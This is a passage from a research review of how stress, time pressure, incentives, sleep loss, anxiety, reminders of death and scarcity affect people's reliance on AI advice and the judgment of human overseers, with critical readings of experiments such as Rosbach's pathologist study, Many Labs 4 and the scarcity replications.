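McGuire and Bernkopf tested this question almost directly in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*. They randomly assigned people to conditions that varied stress, using the Trier Social Stress Test, and motivation, using money. Participants then tried to learn a pattern over many rounds. In each round they got advice from one of two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, which alternated every ten rounds.

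Stress and money both affected how people relied on the reliable partner, but money had the larger effect. Both had less effect, if any, on how people relied on the unreliable partner. People were slower to reject advice than to follow it, especially when it came from the reliable partner, and stressed people who had money to gain made the slowest decisions. McGuire and Bernkopf think these people deliberated more before going against a partner that was usually right.

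The abstract does not report whether stress raised or lowered reliance on the reliable partner. If it lowered reliance, stressed people lost useful help, and if it raised reliance, they may have gained some. Neither result would suggest that stressed reviewers approve whatever the machine produces, because they should then also have followed the unreliable partner more. But participants had a chance to learn which partner to trust. A reviewer with one tool that is nearly always right has a harder job, because nothing signals when it is wrong. *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions* proposes a study closer to this situation, in which the automation is less reliable than people expect and they have to learn from feedback while under stress.

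Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, induced stress differently, by asking 36 people to read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The participants were split into three groups, and the severity of the story varied by group. They then planned their days in quarantine and chose supplies for themselves and for a group, with advice from an AI agent called NAO. As intended, the severe story raised both negative emotions and skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal.

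People who read the severe story said they trusted NAO less, rating it 3.69 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.66 among those who read the mildest story. But they did not follow its advice significantly less. When they chose supplies for the group, they accepted the advice more often (55% of the time when it differed from their first choice, compared with 30%), though this difference was not significant. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed quite large effects on behaviour. The problems also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether anyone used the advice well. It does suggest that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what stressed people do.

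People who work under stress for a living may react differently. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and others in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. The experiment did not involve AI, but if the pattern carries over to reviewing AI output, a stressed reviewer might complete every item on a checklist and still fail to see that the output as a whole makes no sense.

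Hou and colleagues also cite LeBlanc for the idea that the effect of stress depends on whether people think they have the resources to meet a demand. Stress may sharpen their attention if they think they do, but it tends to weaken their memory and their grasp of the whole task if they think they don't. This is close to psychological security, and it would be worth testing with AI advice by putting everyone under the same demands and changing only how able they feel to meet them.

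Such an experiment would also need a group without AI, because the tool itself may cause some of the narrow focus that researchers usually blame on stress. In *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress*, people who worked with automated agents focused narrowly on immediate concerns and had trouble considering several options.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested working professionals, which is rare in this research. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's help. For half the images in each round they had only ten seconds, with a countdown on the screen.

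The researchers used a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The researchers also sorted participants into four bands of professional experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, about as much as the countdown raised it.

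The variant ignores the direction in which people move. If a pathologist who first said 40% sees the AI's 60% and changes her answer to 30%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but this formula gives 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had partly followed the AI. The pathologists also made their two estimates two weeks apart, and some of the change between them is just inconsistency. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also used a regression to estimate how much the AI's figure contributed to the final answers, and got 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Reliance rose by this measure too, so the increase is probably real, but it is small.

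It may also have been sensible. Without AI, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, or by about 13%. When two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the best weight to give the advice is:

best weight = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

If the AI's typical error were the same as an unhurried expert's, the best weight to give its advice without time pressure would be 0.5. An expert whose own error is 13% larger under time pressure should raise that weight to 1.13² ÷ (1.13² + 1), or about 0.56, and the experiment found the same increase of 0.06. This match depends on a guess about the AI's accuracy and should not be taken too seriously, but it shows that people who give advice more weight when rushed are not necessarily judging it worse. The final results fit this reading. With the AI's help, the average error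 was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference too small to be significant.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for cases where wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side after seeing the AI's advice. Of the 38 harmful switches, 19 came from timed images and 19 from untimed ones, so time pressure did not make this mistake more common.

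The researchers argue that the countdown made the mistake worse, since the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. But each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. By a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a gap of 8 could easily be chance.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 online workers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People typically get only 55% of these right. Each worker judged a review, saw an AI's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI misjudged half of them. Everyone did eight reviews with only a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, eight in which a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents, and eight in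 which they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

The time limit lowered accuracy. Among workers who saw an explanation along with the AI's verdict, it also lowered both the repair rate and the survival rate. This looks more like a loss of judgment than greater reliance on the AI, because people who simply followed the AI more often would have repaired more of their mistakes. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that rushed people relied more on the AI, and one worker did report that they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". Among workers who saw no explanation, the time limit lowered the survival rate but hardly changed the repair rate.

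These rates are imprecise, however. Of the eight reviews in each condition, four came with correct advice. Someone who gets 55% right alone will get fewer than two of those four wrong on average, so each person's repair rate rests on about one or two answers. In the study's regressions, the kind of pressure significantly predicted accuracy but did not significantly predict either rate.

Feelings may have played a part. The students with the knapsack problems did badly when they ran out of time, but the workers with a 30-second limit took only 20 seconds on average. Haduong and Smith compare the workers' behavior to choking, when people do badly in important moments because they are anxious. They are probably right that people felt hurried, but they measured trust and attitudes to risk, not anxiety, and a calm person might also answer early to be sure of the bonus.

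Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. Its own experiment depends on this effect, since it tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether people given one hour for a coding task score higher on it than people given four. But Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier findings as mixed, citing Rice and others, who found more dependence on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey, who found less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper about emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people given more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's.

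Some of this conflict may come from whether people answer before or after they see the AI's answer. Someone who has already answered needs time to change her mind, so she may keep her answer if rushed, while someone who sees the AI's answer first can save time by accepting it. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them while they worked, and their own first estimates were two weeks old, which may be why the countdown moved them towards the AI. Most reviewers of AI outputs also see the output before they form a view, so if this explanation is right, deadlines should make them approve more. None of these experiments varied both the order and the deadline to test this.

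### Money, stakes and other people's opinions

*Raising the Stakes*, an earlier version of Haduong and Smith's paper released in 2024, reported that performance pressure improved people's use of AI advice. Haduong and Smith rejected that hypothesis after their experiment with 302 workers. When a wrong answer cost 80 cents, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The pressure did not consistently improve their use of the advice either. The survival rate fell by 6% among those who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. Among those who saw a review with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, the repair rate rose and the survival rate stayed the same.

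A different paper with almost the same title, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), reported a similar result. People with more at stake took longer to decide, but they also tended to follow the AI's wrong advice more often. This second effect was medium-sized, though the researchers describe it only as a trend. The extra time did not reliably improve judgment in either experiment, so a manager can't assume that people who slow down are judging the advice better.

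Rewards for accuracy worked better in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In five experiments, people who could consult an AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know, even though its advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less often, overrode it more often, and gave more correct answers. They were still much less willing to say they didn't know than people who had no AI.

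The hotel reviews may have been too hard for incentives to help. Money can motivate people to use what they know, but it can't help them spot a fake review if they don't know what one looks like. The two experiments also used different incentives. Haduong and Smith took money away for mistakes, while the other researchers rewarded success. Losing 80 cents is a mild threat, and neither incentive is much like the prospect of losing one's job.

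Worrying about what others think is closer to the threats people face at work. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people did a task with AI recommendations and expected a video call afterwards. In the group given more reason to worry about their image, 42 people felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the control group. In that same group, 38 people strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI's recommendations, compared with 55 in the control group. These are self-reports, but they suggest that social discomfort can keep people from taking advice they would otherwise accept. For example, a doctor who doesn't want colleagues to think she depends on a machine might overrule it when it is right.

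### A night without sleep

Overseers are often tired as well as stressed, so it helps to separate the two. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, kept 46 students awake for 24 hours and let another 50 sleep normally. All of them estimated flight distances between European cities, saw an estimate from an adviser, who was an earlier participant, and answered again. One adviser had supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 and was off by 16% on average, while the other had ranked 52nd and was off by 55%. The students knew the ranks and which adviser they were hearing from.

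| Adviser | Weight of advice, rested | Weight of advice, sleepless |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The sleepless students gave more weight to advice overall, but the increase was significant only for the mediocre adviser. This could mean that tired people are worse at discounting poor advice. Yet the extra weight did them little harm. With the good adviser, they improved more than the rested students, and both groups ended up with about 23% error. With the mediocre adviser, they improved somewhat less, but not significantly.

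Part of the reason is that the sleepless students' own estimates were off by 52%, so the mediocre adviser was about as good as they were. As with the pathologists, people who are doing badly have good reason to listen to others. Listening becomes dangerous if the adviser is much worse than they think. The students could not make that mistake because they had been told the advisers' true ranks, but an overseer seldom has such reliable information about how good an AI is at a given task. The advisers were also presented as human, and people may treat an AI differently.

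### Can anxious people tell good advice from bad?

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports the most relevant findings on this question, but they are also the hardest to rely on. According to the paper, which describes eight experiments, anxious people sought more advice and relied on it more than people in a neutral state because anxiety lowered their self-confidence. Other negative emotions did not have this effect. In three of the experiments, anxious people failed to distinguish good advice from bad, and in another they failed to distinguish advisers who had a conflict of interest from those who didn't.

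If this is true of AI advice, an anxious reviewer would trust the tool more just when she was least able to notice its mistakes. That would be worse than the sensible reliance the pathologists may have shown, because she would give bad advice as much weight as good advice.

However, the data behind the paper may no longer be available for anyone to check. After other researchers alleged that some of Francesca Gino's papers contained fabricated data, which she denies, her collaborators set up a website called Many Co-Authors to record who collected and held the data for the papers they wrote with her. Her two co-authors on the anxiety paper, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer, say they don't have the data needed to reproduce any of its eight experiments. They say Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of them and that they don't know about the other three. Brooks once had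 the raw data for one of those three but no longer does.

This record alone does not show that anyone fabricated anything. On the website, "involved" can mean just running a survey on one's own account or managing the research assistants, and many psychologists who published in 2012 would also struggle to find their old files. But it means the co-authors can't use the data to vouch for the results. They say Gino was involved in five of the experiments, including two of the four on telling good advice or advisers from bad. An independent replication with public data would tell us much more than the history of the files can. Until one settles the matter, the finding is best treated as a hypothesis.

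Häusser and colleagues nonetheless cite Gino's paper for the idea that low confidence makes people take more advice, which was one of their reasons for expecting tired students to do so. Rosbach and colleagues cite it for a similar point, but their own data do not depend on it. In their study, pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. Neither study replicates Gino's, because sleep loss and countdowns are different from anxiety.

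### Being afraid of the AI

General anxiety may make people seek more advice, but anxiety about AI probably makes them less open to advice from AI. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on AI advisers and the older research on human ones in *Advice from artificial intelligence*. They conclude that anxious people seek more advice from other humans, while people who are anxious about technology find AI advisers less useful and less acceptable. A possible explanation is that general anxiety lowers people's confidence in themselves, while anxiety about technology lowers their confidence in the AI adviser.

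After the COVID-19 experiment, one participant in the high-stress group told Yang and colleagues that NAO's advice hadn't really mattered when choosing supplies for one person. When choosing for the group, the participant said, "I felt unsure of myself, so I almost always followed its advice". Five others in the high-stress group said something similar, even though that group had given NAO the low trust ratings. They seem to have followed the AI because they trusted themselves even less.

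*It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) distinguishes anticipatory anxiety about AI, which concerns disruptions such as losing one's job, from annihilation anxiety, which concerns losing human identity and autonomy. It reports a U-shaped relationship in which people who used AI moderately were less anxious about it than those who used it very little or a great deal. It also reports that frequent use was associated with dependency but not with anxiety, which is hard to reconcile with the heaviest users being more anxious than moderate ones. A correlation between use and anxiety cannot show whether fear keeps people away from AI or whether using AI changes how afraid they are. How often people use AI is also weak evidence of how well they judge its output.

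Fear of AI can also be integral or incidental to an overseer's decision. Worrying that a tool makes dangerous mistakes is part of checking it, but a reviewer who worries that it will replace her may be reluctant to agree with it even when it is right. Like the distrustful reviewer in the example, she would then resist bad advice well but also reject good advice. Reassuring her about her job might raise her repair rate but lower her survival rate, so a test of whether reassurance helps has to measure both.

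## Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Some overseers fear that AI could kill everyone, and people who hear them explain why may start thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which appears in many psychology textbooks, such thoughts make people defensive.

### What the theory predicts

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed the theory in 1986, drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to the theory, as *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* explains, knowing that they will die could cause people devastating anxiety, but they contain it with a cultural worldview, self-esteem and close relationships. A worldview is a set of beliefs about what the world is like and how to behave in it. It may offer literal immortality, such as a place in heaven, or symbolic immortality, such as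 a park named after one's family. People gain self-esteem by living up to its standards. A reminder of death, which researchers call mortality salience, should therefore make people defend their worldview and think less of anyone who criticises it.

*Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes a "dual process" version of the theory, in which people who are consciously thinking about death first use proximal defences, such as turning off the news or telling themselves that they aren't in a high-risk group. In this version, they use distal defences, such as affirming their culture's values, only once death has left their conscious thoughts.

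This is why most experiments include a delay. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Participants write a few lines about how their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them when they die, while a control group writes about toothache. Everyone then fills in a mood questionnaire, which creates a delay of about a minute. They then read one essay by an admirer of their country and another by a critic, and rate how likeable, intelligent and knowledgeable each writer is and how far they agree. If the gap between the two sets of ratings is wider among people who wrote about death, this counts as defending their worldview.

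If overseers react this way, talk of extinction could make them judge evidence by which side it comes from. A member of a release committee might decide that an outside critic of her company is not very bright, and so ignore a sound warning. She would probably not notice the cause, because she would no longer be thinking about death.

But the theory is flexible enough to support other predictions. A reviewer who prides herself on being sceptical might defend that value by checking outputs more carefully. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which applies the theory to warnings about AI, predicts that people will minimise, avoid or reject messages that remind them of death. Loyalty, extra care and avoidance would affect oversight differently, so it matters which of them, if any, reliably happens.

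### The replications

In 2010, Brian Burke and two colleagues pooled the published experiments and found a large average effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad give it as d = 0.82, which would mean the average person reminded of death was more defensive than 79% of the control group. The effect is about four times as large as that of acute stress on working memory.

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce a classic result from a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and others, using 2,220 participants at 21 American labs. About half the labs followed a protocol developed with advice from the original authors and other experts, and the rest designed their own from the published description. Klein and colleagues couldn't tell whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, because the effect did not appear in either group. In the published version, the overall effect was g =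 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

Three defenders of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, objected that Klein and colleagues had not followed their preregistered plan. The three read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition. When they left out the labs with smaller samples, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under both sets of exclusions and under their own. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In the table, a figure of 5 means the data were five times more probable if death reminders have no effect than if they have the same positive effect in every lab. A figure below 1 favours the positive effect. The numbers of participants are in brackets.

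| Exclusions chosen by | Everyone | White and US-born | Strong American identity as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 5.4 (1,544) | 4.2 (1,223) | 4.5 (1,070) |
| Chatard and colleagues | 2.2 (699) | 0.95 (378) | 0.79 (225) |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | 10.3 (2,211) | 14.0 (983) | 2.8 (272) |

The last two columns test the original authors' idea that the effect might appear only in people who identify with the America the essays are about. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves Chatard and colleagues with as few as 225 people, about a tenth of the original sample, and their figures are too close to 1 to be much evidence either way. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried all 45 distinct combinations of exclusions. Of these, 43 favoured no effect, and the other two favoured an effect only weakly, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

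These odds depend partly on the effect size the researchers expected, about 0.4. Evidence against an effect of that size is weaker evidence against a very small one. With Chatard's exclusions, the estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, though every interval included zero. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), the first version of the reanalysis, concluded that effects this small make the whole field uninformative. That seems too harsh because 0.18, though far below 0.82, is close to the effect of stress on working memory.

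Defenders can also blame the timing. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and an election might well change how Americans react to a critic of America. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), a short account of the project, reports that at least one of the original authors had said they would not run the study in that period.

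But it can't explain the failures at other times and in other countries. Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran two preregistered experiments, one with 100 Norwegian students in 2015 and one with 784 Americans online in 2019. The Norwegians who wrote about death preferred the patriotic essay by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, and the control group preferred it by 2.4. For the Americans, the figures were 1.15 and 1.17. The American experiment used the standard mood questionnaire, but the Norwegian one had only an unrelated task that might have served as a delay.

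The Norwegian students also read two essays about security after a terrorist attack, one defending democratic rights and open debate and the other favouring surveillance and control. This task is closer to a legislator's work than rating a patriot is, and death reminders made no significant difference here either. When asked how they would share an imaginary lottery prize, Norwegians who had written about death were somewhat more generous to friends and charities, though not significantly, while Americans who had done so were significantly less generous. Because these results point in opposite directions, they may well be due to chance.

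*Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* reports three more studies, the largest with 1,356 people. Their combined effect was 0.09, just short of significance (p = 0.058). In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which death reminders had made people prefer an essay about how humans differ from animals. They tested 128 volunteers and found no evidence of the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report a set of failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*.

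### Eight hundred studies

A handful of replications can cast doubt on hundreds of successful experiments if those experiments were small and journals published them selectively. Most of these experiments were small, with an average of about 28 people in each group. With groups of that size, a difference has to exceed about d = 0.54 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, every published effect would be larger than about 0.54, even if death reminders did nothing.

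*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by reviewing between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Chen and colleagues used several methods to correct for failed studies that were never published, and got different results. Some methods still showed a significant overall effect. Another, which estimates what an extremely large study would find, gave a result near zero and slightly opposite to the predicted direction. They concluded that some of the studies had detected real effects, but that many individual findings may be spurious.

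The defenders advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18 (a d of about 0.37) and to test 200 people in each group. If the true effect is that large, an experiment with 28 people per group will detect it about a quarter of the time, and one with 200 per group will nearly always detect it. So even if the defenders are right about the size of the effect, most of the original experiments should have failed to detect it.

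Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. It estimates that if researchers had published every study they ran, about 11% would have had significant results. The margin of error extends down to 5%, the rate expected from chance alone. It therefore argues that the significant results could all be false positives, except for 15 that are too strong to be luck, though even those could come from errors or fraud.

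Chen and colleagues reply to this sort of argument that an average over good and bad experiments is a poor guide to the good ones. Their own estimates do vary so widely that they expect the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between −1.05 and 1.77. But Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) points out that if true effects follow a bell curve with this range, about three in ten must run in the wrong direction, many of them strongly, yet no published study reports one. Either researchers have hidden a great many such results or the variation is partly an artefact of the statistical model. If it is an artefact, defenders can't use it to show that some experiments produce large effects.

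The debate was still going in July 2025, when the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared the social psychology of death finished. A week later he published a rebuttal by Steven Heine, one of Chen's co-authors, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory’s Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Inzlicht, 2025).

A more specific defence is that death reminders make people follow whatever norm is on their minds. If so, reminding a committee of both death and its duty to be careful might make it more careful. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 tests of this idea and found an effect of 0.34, but their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15 after they corrected for publication bias. Burke, whose earlier review had found the large average, was a co-author.

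Reminders of death may make people slightly more conservative. *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern et al., 2017), a review of research on threat and conservatism, found an effect of between r = 0.08 and 0.13. It found no reliable association between conservatism and fear of death as a lasting trait. Publication bias could account for an effect as small as that of the reminders, and a shift in political views is different from a failure to weigh evidence.

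### Thinking about death without becoming defensive

A large study supported one part of the theory, that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), more than 3,400 students at 22 labs in 11 countries wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some of them then filled in the missing letters in 25 words, six of which could become words about death. For example, COFF _ _ could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, or about one extra word for every six people. Other students made words from jumbled letters, and for them the difference was 0.06. Both differences were statistically significant.

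So the writing task does bring death to mind a little, but the theory also requires those thoughts to make people defend their worldview. Rife and colleagues didn't test that second step, as they didn't ask participants to rate a patriot or a critic. Writing about any subject tends to bring related words to mind, and they acknowledge that their result may be just an example of this. Many Labs 4 tested whether the reminder of death made people defend their worldview, and found that it did not.

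A defender could answer that the reminder was too weak, since it produced only one extra word for every six people. Rife and colleagues suggest that the usual tasks may not make people think about death enough to set off a defence. This would reconcile their result with the failed replications, and it leaves open whether a stronger reminder would work. But about 80% of the experiments in Burke's review used the same writing task, so if it is too weak, their large effects need another explanation.

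The results also contradict the common assumption that the defence takes time to appear because people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later. Rife and colleagues found that students produced more death-related words immediately after writing than after reading an article about a hotel. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* argues that ignoring this contradiction "trends toward degenerative science". Yet an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' review found that experiments with several delays had more statistical power than others. Perhaps delays help for some other reason, which the theory would then need to explain.

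It is also unclear how often these experiments make anyone feel threatened. According to *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory*, researchers had until recently rarely studied whether thinking about death causes anxiety, though some newer experiments suggest that it does. The Norwegian students who wrote about death scored lower than the others on a measure of heart rhythm that often falls under stress, but the difference was not statistically significant. So even if reminders of death reliably made people defend their worldviews, that would be uncertain evidence about psychological security.

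### Extinction as the reminder

Human extinction is an unusual reminder of death because it would also destroy the culture through which people hope to live on. Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) point out that the theory therefore has conflicting implications. A threat to one's whole culture should make people defend it, but a legacy, such as a park named after one's family, offers less comfort if nobody will be left to enjoy it. They tested this by showing people an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video, with or without a reminder of their own death. The dangers they considered included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but not AI.

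No published experiment appears to have used extinction by AI as the reminder and then measured worldview defence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people apocalyptic warnings about AI, but the results the University of Zurich describes are about how much people worried about AI's present harms.

Such an experiment would need a different measure from the patriotic essays. Unlike death in general, extinction by AI may be part of what most overseers are deciding about, so a reviewer who flags more safety reports after reading about extinction may have learned that more is at stake. The experimenter could give her equally sound reports, some from her own company and some from a rival. If reading about extinction makes her harder on the rival's reports and easier on her own company's, it has made her more loyal to her company and worse at oversight.

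## Does scarcity use up the capacity to think?

Overseers probably worry about running out of time far more often than they think about dying. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that a shortage of time affects the mind much as a shortage of money does. They call both scarcity, which they define as having less of something than one feels one needs.

Mullainathan and Shafir argue in *Scarcity* that people who are short of something keep thinking about it. This helps them meet the most pressing need but leads them to neglect other things, an effect known as tunnelling. In their theory, the preoccupation also leaves people less capacity for reasoning and self-control, an effect termed a bandwidth tax. One of their examples is Mullainathan himself, who was short of time. His deadlines had gone from overdue to "alarmingly late", and his car registration sticker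 had expired.

If the theory is right, a reviewer with a long queue might check the output in front of her carefully but forget to report a pattern that will cause trouble next month (tunnelling). She might also reason less well about both (the bandwidth tax). These are separate claims, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

### The founding experiments

In 2012, Mullainathan, Shafir and Anuj Shah published five experiments in which people played games with large or small budgets. In one, 68 people fired blueberries at targets with a slingshot. "Rich" players had 150 shots (15 per level), and "poor" players had 30 (three per level). Some players could borrow shots from later levels, but each borrowed shot took two from their total.

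The poor players aimed for longer. When players couldn't borrow, the poor ones also scored more per shot than the rich ones (2.31 points against 1.67), which the researchers took as a sign of greater focus. But poor players who could borrow borrowed heavily and scored less than poor players who couldn't. Two experiments with a trivia game, in which players borrowed seconds instead of shots, had the same result. In another trivia experiment, previews of the next question helped the rich players but not the poor ones, who seemed too absorbed in the current question to look ahead.

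Mullainathan and Shafir published the second founding paper in 2013 with Anandi Mani and Jiaying Zhao. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500. While the shoppers considered what to do, they worked on Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but poorer shoppers did much worse when it cost $1,500. *Scarcity*, a chapter of online course notes with the same title as the book, puts the loss at 13 to 14 IQ points.

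The researchers also tested 464 Indian sugarcane farmers, who get most of their income at harvest. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 reasoning problems before the harvest and 5.45 after it. To check whether the farmers had improved just through practice, the researchers tested another 100 farmers only after the harvest. These farmers did about as well on the reasoning problems as the first group had after the harvest.

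Stress did not seem to explain the difference. In an earlier study, 188 farmers had higher blood pressure and made more mistakes on a test of self-control before the harvest. The difference in mistakes remained after the researchers adjusted for blood pressure and heart rate, and they attributed it to preoccupation with money. If they are right, a reviewer who juggles too many demands could reason less well even when she does not feel threatened.

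### Borrowing from later rounds

In *An exercise in self-replication* (Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2019), the same researchers repeated all five games, with 876 to 1,439 people in each analysis. Another team had failed to reproduce the first experiment, in which "poor" players in a word game did worse on a later attention test. Of the 13 original analyses, nine replicated, two gave much weaker results in the same direction, and two did not replicate.

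| Measure | 2012: poor, rich | 2019: poor, rich |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time aiming a level's first shot | 3.2 s, 2.3 s | 3.3 s, 2.5 s |
| Share of shots borrowed | 24%, 2% | 20%, 3% |
| Share of time borrowed (trivia game) | 22%, 8% | 29%, 8% |
| Correct answers on the attention test | 45.1, 52.9 | 44.1, 42.0 |

Overborrowing is therefore a solid result, for time as well as for shots. The evidence that players did it because they neglected the future is much weaker. In 2012, poor players who aimed longer also borrowed more (a correlation of 0.34), as expected if absorption in the present level made them forget later ones. In 2019, the correlation was −0.01. The previews no longer made a significant difference to rich players either.

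tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, argue that the rules of the blueberry game explain both the better scores and the borrowing. The first shot on a level earned 2.8 points on average because there were plenty of targets to hit, while a rich player's fifteenth earned only 0.7. Poor players had a higher average because they never took the later, less profitable shots. On the first three shots of each level, which everyone could take, rich and poor players in the 2019 data scored about the same. The poor players' longer aim had gained them nothing.

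The rules also gave poor players more chances to borrow. Players could borrow only after they had used up a level's shots. In the original experiment, poor players ran out on 45% of levels and rich players on 2%. When they had the chance, poor players borrowed 69% of the time and rich players always did. That comparison is shaky because fewer than half of the rich players ever had the chance, and those who did may have been unusual.

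tho Pesch and colleagues therefore ran a new version with 174 people in which everyone had the same number of chances to protect their future points. On each of the first ten levels, players could spend shots on insurance against a drought. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were not. Poor players bought 4.7 of the good policies on average and rich players bought 4.9, a negligible difference. Poor players were also less likely to buy the bad ones, though neglect of the future should have made them worse at judging insurance.

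This is good evidence against the idea that scarcity makes people ignore later downsides they have been told about. It is weaker evidence about downsides that nobody points out, because the game displayed each offer on the screen and players had to pass a comprehension test first. The researchers also tested fewer people than they had planned and replaced their preregistered analysis with the one Shah and colleagues had used.

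The idea that people pay more attention to whatever they lack has held up better. Tho Pesch and colleagues accept earlier findings that people who are short of money remember prices better and spot money-related words faster. They disagree with Shah and colleagues about whether this leaves less attention for other things. Shah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Brandon Tomm and Zhao, in which people with a small restaurant budget spent more of their time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount. But those people were no less likely to ask for the discount, so they may have needed less time to read about it.

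### Money worries and reasoning

The evidence for the bandwidth tax has held up less well. According to the course notes, Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten found that the result with the shoppers depended on sorting them into "rich" and "poor" groups instead of using their actual incomes. Mani's team recovered the effect by pooling three of their experiments, but a large effect should not have depended so much on whether the shoppers were grouped.

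In a much larger test, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016, *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*) randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday had less money, but they did no worse on tests of cognitive function, and their choices were no less consistent. They had a stronger preference for receiving money sooner but were no more inclined to put off work, so the researchers concluded that this preference came from being short of cash rather than from caring less about the future.

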